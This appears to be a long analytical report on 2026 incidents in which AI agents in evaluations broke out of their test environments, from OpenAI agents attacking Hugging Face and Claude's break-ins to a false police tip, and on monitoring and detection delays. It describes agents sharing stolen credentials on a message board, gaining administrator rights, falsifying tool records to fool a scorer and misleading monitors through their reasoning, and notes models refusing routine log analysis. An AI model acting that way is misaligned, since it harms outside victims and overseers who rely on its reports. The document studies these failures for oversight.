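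*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, says that several security layers, including the central SIEM, had produced signals earlier. It says nobody connected them in time because the systems didn't raise the criticality of the alerts. Neither account gives the time of the first alert, so the 46 hours are only an upper limit on the time to detect. Most of those hours fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its paging so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that at least one alert had waited until Monday.

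*The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, calls the critical measure "time to conviction", which seems close to the time to diagnose. The term suits this case because Hugging Face had alerts before it had an explanation.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes Hugging Face's description of how it reconstructed the attack. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from 02:28 on 9 July onwards and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. According to noze, 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed.

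Much of this evidence came from the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over an unprotected application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. While shutting them out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from that application and then matched them with its own records from the servers and programming interface under attack. Retrieving the logs was partly luck, since the agents could have deleted them or the application could have shut down before anyone reached it.

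Even a complete log can be hard to read. The agents had encoded much of the data they sent, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. It first tried to use Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models for the analysis, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

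The two companies' timelines differ in places. noze reports that an agent ran its first command with full privileges in the Modal customer's application at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists the first command there at 08:30 and the first confirmation of full privileges at 11:34. OpenAI may be missing several hours of activity, or the two companies may have used different standards of proof. The difference could affect any calculation of how much time OpenAI had to intervene.

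### From the alert of 19 July to the link with Hugging Face

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July concerned a later attack, in which agents in ExploitGym runs were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. A monitoring tool had detected unusual identity-related calls by accounts belonging to the package mirror. At first, nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out almost six days earlier.

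Some of the agents used another internal model. They found key material that earlier agents had left in parts of the mirror's cache that anyone on the cluster could read, and used it to regain administrator rights.

| Time on 19 July | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises an alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents list and read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents control a host machine | 3 h 56 min |
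| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | An agent completes its assigned task | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 h 34 min |

To protect the 956 secrets, OpenAI would have needed to understand the alert and stop the agents within 2 hours and 40 minutes. Its report doesn't include the time somebody opened the alert, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 5 hours and 34 minutes was spent waiting for a person and how much on diagnosis. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is headquartered.

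The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials or say what they would have allowed. Depending on the credentials' permissions, someone holding them might be able to read the tool's data, send it false data or interfere with its operation. The responders had learned of the attack from a cybersecurity monitoring tool, but from 14:43 onwards they had less reason to trust it. A lack of further alerts could mean either that the agents had stopped or that the tool no longer detected them. The responders would have needed a separate source, such as network records stored elsewhere, to tell the difference.

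Containment took much longer than the first stop. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The administrator account created at 16:48 remained in place for more than eight hours, until 00:55. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the internal model family behind most of the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July, they found another checkpoint from that family still running. Containment was complete between about half a day and ten days after the alert, depending on which of these events is taken as the end.

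OpenAI read about the Hugging Face intrusion before realising that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, saying that it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package mirror during its own investigation.

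### How the choice of dates changes the time to detect

The time to detect depends here on which events count as the compromise and the alert. The table gives the possible intervals in days.

| Start | To the alert of 27 June | To the security incident of 5 July | To the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stray file, 20 April | About 68 | 76.5 | 90.2 |
| First internet access, 26 May | About 32 | 40.1 | 53.7 |
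| Administrator rights on the mirror, 26 June | Less than 1.2 | 9.0 | 22.7 |
| Internet access again, 8 July | | | 11.5 |
| First command at Hugging Face, 11 July | | | 7.8 |

The table omits the shortest interval. OpenAI could claim to have detected the forbidden internet access almost immediately, because the internal team saw it at about the time it began. The longest interval, from the stray file to the alert that finally stopped the tests, is 90 days.

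For the agents' unauthorised internet access, the fairest figure is probably the 54 days from 26 May to 19 July, although OpenAI interrupted the access for about two days in July. The 11.5-day figure better measures how the monitoring performed after the rebuild. The 7.8-day figure is the most misleading. It is shorter than Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, but the alert on 19 July was not about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring never detected that attack. OpenAI learned of it on 20 July, about nine days after the agents' first command there, and only with Hugging Face's help.

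### Which step failed

The cluster recorded most of the agents' actions. OpenAI could later say to the minute when an agent wrote a file in April or read a secret in July, and it had stored the reasoning of well over a thousand agents.

The main gap in the records was that the mirror's log didn't show which agent had made a request with the shared credential. Sharing the credential also meant that staff couldn't cut off one agent alone. OpenAI removed the shared credential on 6 July but didn't replace it with individual accounts everywhere. One agent noted in its reasoning that it could browse the new mirror without logging in, so some requests may have carried no account name.

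Wijk and colleagues worked out who wrote messages on the board by comparing their text with the commands in the transcripts. The agents also signed messages with names they had made up, often based on the name of their task. These names helped the investigators follow conversations, but no system had issued or checked them.

OpenAI reports no alerts for the first notes on the mirror, the new administrator accounts or the renewed internet access in July. The agents' reasoning did not trigger any either, although they openly discussed cheating, stolen credentials and one another's messages. A monitor that read a random 0.2% of transcripts, about the rate at which Anthropic's monitors sampled the traffic containing that company's own incidents, would have had a 91% chance of reading at least one of the 1,200 that used the message board. With only the 53 agents of the first three hours, the chance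 would have been about 10%. Sampling at that rate would therefore probably have come too late to stop the board from forming, but it could have revealed the board before the attack peaked.

Responders interpreted the alert of 27 June at least partly correctly. They identified the test that had caused it, the message board and the use of the mirror as a stepping stone. But the leaders who handled the outage eight days later don't seem to have heard about these findings or the sighting on 26 May. A better detector would not have solved this, because people in the company already had the information but weren't the ones deciding whether the tests should restart.

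It is less clear who had the authority to stop a run. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that stopping wasn't required, which leaves open who decided and whether they could have ordered a stop themselves. Its later plan to clarify who decides on a pause suggests that the rules were vague. Responders did stop the tests on 19 July, and the delay occurred somewhere between the alert and their decision.

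### What METR and Redwood found in the transcripts

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, some tool records were false, showing a different command from the one the machine had run. In one case, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then waited, but the result came back at once and read "SPOOFTEST", a mismatch that an investigator could spot. All the cases the researchers found were small tests of this kind, and the agents' preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts. More careful falsification would have been harder to find, and the researchers'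 automated search missed some of the known cases.

This finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the system had written it, and Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that either. But an unaltered log can still contain a false result. To check a tool record, an investigator needs a second record that the agent couldn't influence, such as a list of processes kept outside the container. Some of these agents had also gained control of the virtual machine around their container, so a record kept there might not have been safe from them.

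The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The researchers could establish what the agents were trying to do because the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded from their reasoning that they were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked.

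The investigation had considerable limits:

- OpenAI set the period it covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.
- The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal model. They asked for data and received it.
- Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because resets of the containers had erased it. The researchers estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
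- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them and tested the method on 20 actions for which OpenAI supplied exact times.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator rights over the mirror. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but can't exclude it.

There was so much text that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attacking agents also ran on. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

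OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report before publication. The researchers say the report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Their findings on the number of agents and the false tool records are probably reliable in outline. They didn't examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the accounts of 26 May and 27 June rely on OpenAI's own statements, except for whatever its hired advisers, including CrowdStrike, checked.

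### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI argues that its test environment had several layers of protection and that agents got past them by finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. It also says the monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

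Although the vulnerabilities were new and few security teams would have expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves, OpenAI had evidence of the other contributing factors before July. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found during its investigation that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Staff could have used old scores to list the unsolved tasks and watched those runs more closely. They had also seen the message board on 26 May and again on 27 June, so the combination of these factors was less of a surprise by 8 July.

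OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair explanation for the April file, which looked unimportant at the time, but a weaker one for 27 June, when responders had an alert, a largely correct diagnosis and a run they could have paused with little disruption. However, no developer had yet reported agents breaking into another company on this scale, so the responders had no similar case to compare it with.

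A month before OpenAI published its report, Forlini argued in *Fortune* that if the company had been completely unaware of its agents' activities, its ability to monitor them responsibly was in doubt. She also quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had told reporters that models now have so many capabilities that one can lose track of any single one. The report partly answered her criticism and partly made it more damaging, since it showed that some employees had known about the message board and the forbidden internet access for weeks.

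Schneier asked why the US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a laboratory. In a prosecution, the records of 26 May and 27 June would probably matter more than those of the attack, because they show what OpenAI's staff knew before it began.

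## Incidents found by searching old records, July to October 2026

OpenAI's staff received alerts about their agents in June and July 2026, though they misjudged the first one. Several other break-ins by AI agents that year were discovered only weeks or months later, when somebody searched stored transcripts or an outsider asked about them.

The Hugging Face case prompted the first such search. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on Thursday 23 July. That day, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By Friday they had identified three incidents. The earliest was from April, so the evidence of it had been in storage for about three months.

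### Claude's four break-ins

Anthropic disclosed the three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, from January, in an alignment assessment published on 9 September. All four happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, an outside company. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

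| Model | What it did outside the test | A sign left in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 (January) | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine | Eight failed attempts to exit the task |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and reached a database of real user data | Reasoning that recognised the company as real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems | New accounts on outside services |
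| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Scans of about 9,000 targets |

In the January incident, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to exit the test before it attacked anyone, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026). An alert for repeated exit attempts would have shown staff that the test was broken while the model was still inside it.

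A more general alert, triggered by any outbound connection, would have covered all four cases because the machines were supposed to be offline. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would often have left time to act on an alert. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

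Neither of the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the activity. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, has security systems that automatically removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from its own review.

### How a retrospective search works

To search old runs, investigators need a complete set of transcripts and a monitor that can read them. They also need network records to confirm that the events in the transcripts happened.

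It is hard to find every incident in old records. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs used an agentic search, in which an AI agent does much of the searching, and it missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The January incident was among them. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have continued to believe that there were only three incidents.

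Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement-learning runs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for harmful behaviour.

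The first stage has to use little compute. It can produce many false alarms because the second stage removes them, but the second stage cannot recover a transcript that the first stage wrongly rejects. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases is a useful check, but at the 95% confidence level, a method that finds four out of four could still be missing about half of all similar cases. Staff also knew about these four when they designed the search, which made the test easier than one using cases they didn't know about.

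Investigators also have to interpret the transcripts they find. In September, Anthropic said its July report should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to see the results as evidence that the system was real. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model continued to take offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

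Anthropic's newer offline monitors, which read the chain of thought, had the same difficulty. When the company ran them on the old incidents, they caught all but the Mythos 5 case, which they missed because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Network logs can show whether traffic left a test environment when the transcript is unclear. Test designers often include realistic company names and addresses, so a public address in a transcript may be part of the simulation. If the firewall logged a connection to that address at the same time, the traffic left the test. The firewall log may also contain connections missing from the transcript. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that at least some network logs existed.

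### The chance of finding an incident by sampling

Anthropic's offline monitors already sampled some internal traffic before July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's analysis of a document that Anthropic published on 14 August, gives a sampling rate of 0.2% for the traffic in which the cybersecurity incidents occurred. Anthropic's April update includes the same rate among others.

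The formula used earlier for coverage also applies here. If a monitor selects each transcript independently with probability r, and k transcripts contain evidence of an incident, the chance that it reads at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 0.002 and k = 3, the chance of sampling at least one of the incident's transcripts is 1 − 0.998³, or about 0.6%. For an even chance, (1 − r)ᵏ must be at most one half, so k must be at least ln 0.5 / ln 0.998 ≈ 346.2. The incident would therefore need to appear in at least 347 transcripts. The table applies the same calculation to all the sampling rates Anthropic has used for internal traffic.

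| Share sampled | Chance of reading at least one of three | Transcripts needed for a 50% chance | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 3 | 11 |
| 5% | 14% | 14 | 59 |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 0.02% | 0.06% | 3,466 | 14,978 |

The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A 0.2% sample would have contained about 282 runs and had a 1.2% chance of including any of the six. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate how often models do something common, such as cheating in 5% of runs, but almost useless for finding a break-in that happens less than once in 20,000 runs.

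If the monitor samples single exchanges with the model instead of whole transcripts, longer runs are more likely to be sampled. A run with 1,000 exchanges would have an 86% chance of contributing at least one. But that exchange might be harmless, and the monitor might misread a harmful one.

If the monitor flags a share d of the harmful exchanges it reads, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rd)ᵏ. METR's figures for the Mythos 5 incident suggest that d was about 50% when the monitor wasn't given the chain of thought and 1% when it was. At a 0.2% sampling rate, it would take 693 harmful actions to reach a 50% chance of a flag without the chain of thought, and almost 35,000 with it. These figures are optimistic, because if an agent's excuse keeps the monitor from flagging one action, the same excuse will probably work again later in the run.

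### Criticism from Congress

On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that nothing in the company's replies suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". He noted that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, when the earliest incident then known was about three months old.

The review started before any victim complained, and Anthropic had presented it as proactive for that reason. But OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, and Anthropic has not pointed to any alert of its own from before 23 July. The sampling figures also support Casar. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, Anthropic's offline monitoring would probably have missed the incidents however long it ran, unless somebody decided to search that traffic in full.

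Anthropic says it had deliberately removed the usual safeguards for testing, and that neither company knew the machines were online. It therefore first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but revised that judgement in September. This explanation fits the missing classifiers better than the missing alert, because a log of outbound connections would not have affected Claude's score.

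Anthropic also told Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that no outsider could check this without the logs. A week later, Anthropic reported that the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents, and that the classifiers in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine one of the cases.

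In his letter, Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, whether the companies had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. He also complained that Anthropic had not said what period the 141,006 runs covered or whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident seven days later.

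METR may be able to answer more of these questions. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

### Medicare, Gemini and a false police tip

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, by Parnes's count. About half reached an outside party. Parnes's total is over 80 when he includes other documented cases.

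On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August, while reviewing its agents' past runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it. Like Anthropic's, the Gemini and Meta cases reportedly happened in tests run by an outside partner. Parnes counts Meta's case but gives no date or delay for it. His article is an opinion piece, so these timings are less certain than those Anthropic published about its own review.

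The false police tip is better documented because the police issued a statement. On 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to send invented information about an unsolved homicide. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the website's spam filter caught the message and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the automated test. It told the police on 7 October, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

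| Event | Discovery | Delay | Record that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into a third party's machine, January | August | 6 to 8 months | Transcripts gathered for METR |
| Earliest of Claude's other three break-ins, April | 24 July | About 3 months | Evaluation transcripts |
| Gemini breaks into three companies, May | Unclear | About 4 months to confirmation | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | August, reportedly | 84 days to notification | Unclear |
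| Claude sends a false police tip, 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Transcripts, in a wider review |

The delays in the table cover different intervals. The 72 days for the police tip run until Anthropic discovered it, while the 84 days for Medicare run until OpenAI told the government. The police tip delay was 81 days when measured the same way as the Medicare delay, so the two were almost equally long.

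Victims need to be notified quickly, because they can investigate only if their own logs still exist. Parnes notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. An agency with that policy would have had six days left to save its records of the Medicare access. Anthropic began notifying the victims of its first three incidents on 27 July, when an intrusion from April was between 88 and 117 days old. A victim that kept logs for 90 days would probably have lost the evidence already, and Anthropic's transcripts would be the main surviving account.

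Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers the police tip and other cases that the wider review found. In those other cases, Claude submitted real forms, ran commands on a university's server, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company rates these cases as much less severe than the four break-ins and says they had minimal effect.

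The September search had covered many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, yet the police tip came to light almost three weeks after Anthropic published the results. The search may not have included that run, or it may have missed the tip because the run involved no break-in. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. A monitor that checked the run against those instructions might therefore have found no violation. Investigators can search old transcripts only for harms they have thought of, so each new type of incident may require another search.

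According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts from training, internal agent use and evaluations with web access. The number of known cases may well rise further.

### A test by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed similar behaviour much sooner. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets. According to ai.rud.is, there were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempted attack on an open-source software project.

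Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August mentioned these results, so they became public no more than 20 days after the first run. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts and relied on AISI's account.

AISI had two advantages over Anthropic. It knew its agents were online, so it had a reason to check what they did there, and it had few enough runs, 122, to examine them all. Its speed did not protect the targets, because the agents had already acted. Its test began two days after Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations because of the same danger.

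### A setting that disabled blocking and logging

The Risk Report also revealed a much longer failure on the human-feedback platforms where Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to Claude and judge its answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons blocked nothing on these platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. The companies that supplied the contractors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them.

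The cause was a flag, a setting attached to each request, that turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic had intended it only for internal use. According to ai.rud.is, the system stopped recording the classifiers' warnings but kept the conversations. Staff who looked at the usual monitoring data would have seen no warnings from the contractors' traffic, whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous. Comparing an independent count of requests with the number the classifiers had checked could have revealed the problem.

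Because the transcripts survived, Anthropic could search them later. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the human users had written during the period and sorted the results:

| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Other | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

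The check was weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Contractors in those exercises ask for dangerous information as part of their job, and Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have been hired for this work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, staff read about 8% of the group in which such a person would have been hardest to notice. Finding nothing harmful in 30 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as about 34 harmful conversations among the 378. The result also depends on how many harmful requests Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

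An outside tip exposed a separate problem on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models, including Mythos Preview, for work they had not been assigned. Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. Reporting only the time to contain would leave out those weeks.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February, did not treat the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company now says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

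A retrospective search cannot examine activity that left no transcript. In another case from the Risk Report, described by ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents without the usual permission checks, and one subagent deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

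## How training runs and evaluations have been monitored since August 2026

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their research while they rebuilt its monitoring. By mid-August OpenAI had paused training of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (reprinted on the blog thezvi). Misalignment here means behaviour the developer doesn't want, such as deception, cheating or acting without permission. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models.

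Both companies then extended to training runs and evaluations the kind of monitoring they already used for coding agents.

### Protections that apply to every job

OpenAI's August action plan includes security measures for its whole research environment: network and access protections, tighter confinement of running code, regular automated security tests, and better monitoring and alerts. Before July, the strictness of the network rules varied by workload. A common baseline is easier to monitor because an alert rule written for one job also works for the others.

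Anthropic had started similar work in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. It also retired some shared internal services, began recording more activity on host machines, and cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data. These measures didn't prevent the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, because those happened during evaluations that ran in another company's environment.

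Blocking connections by default also makes the network log more useful. Every blocked entry comes from a job that attempted a connection nobody had approved, whereas on an open network a monitor has to pick out the suspicious connections from thousands of ordinary ones.

Records from the identity service, the network and the control plane are a sensible minimum for every job, since agents don't normally write them. Sensors on host machines can also record processes and file changes, but they need to run outside the virtual machine around the agent's container, because some of the July agents took over that virtual machine.

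Decoys, like the fake copies of weights that RAND suggested, could also help. The July agents collected credentials wherever they found them, so a fake credential that no job needs might well have attracted one of them.

### Why most alerts are false

Almost all runs on a research cluster are harmless, so even an accurate monitor that reads every run will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 10 runs in a million are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate):

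- True alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts concern a harmful run. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need 168 hours, or about four working weeks, to check all 1,009.

For a share p of harmful runs, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is:

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When harmful runs are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add one true alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 500 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a team would have to test the monitor on about 333,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

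It is easier to add a second monitor that reads only the runs the first one flags. In the table below, the second stage keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. A third stage keeps 90% of the remaining true alerts and 10% of the remaining false ones.

| Stage | Runs it reads | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
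| Second | 1,009 | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Third | 18 | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

The later stages can be thorough without using much more computing power overall. If the second monitor used 100 times as much computing power per run as the first, it would add only about 10% to the total. But every stage also discards some true alerts, so with three stages the team finds about seven of the ten harmful runs instead of nine.

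The arithmetic also probably underestimates false alarms. If one model flags a harmless run by mistake, a similar model reading the same text may well flag it too. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, staff would still have 200 to read. A later stage is therefore more useful if it examines different evidence.

Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks. It discovered that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

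### OpenAI's four layers

The system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 follows this logic, with cheap checks first and expensive ones later.

The first layer uses activation probes. As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. OpenAI tuned its probes to catch as much as possible, which also causes more false alarms.

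Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended) and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of models, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Still, OpenAI has good reason to look beyond written reasoning. It has acknowledged a decrease in how well monitors can read GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

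A probe learns from examples and may miss behaviour that doesn't resemble them. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the meantime, OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

This random sample is better for estimating how much the probes miss than for catching a rare incident. If the probes flagged seven of ten harmful runs, a 5% sample of the unflagged runs would have only a 14% chance of including any of the other three. But if the next layer found 40 cases of cheating in the sample, staff could estimate that the probes had missed about 800 in all.

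The second layer is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning of its most capable models directly to this reviewer, without using the probes. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing this work at least every 30 minutes.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, check what the evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. If the flag is for a network scan during a cybersecurity test, for example, the investigator can check the task to see whether the scanned machines were legitimate targets. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, where somebody may need to step in, and for alignment, where the behaviour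 is worth studying even if it caused no immediate danger.

For evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, the last automated layer compares the transcript with network logs, other telemetry and information from earlier incidents. It is the first layer to use evidence that the agent didn't write. In other workloads, the security investigator can alert a person directly.

Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases. This could help with an incident like the one in July, in which many agents each contributed only a small step.

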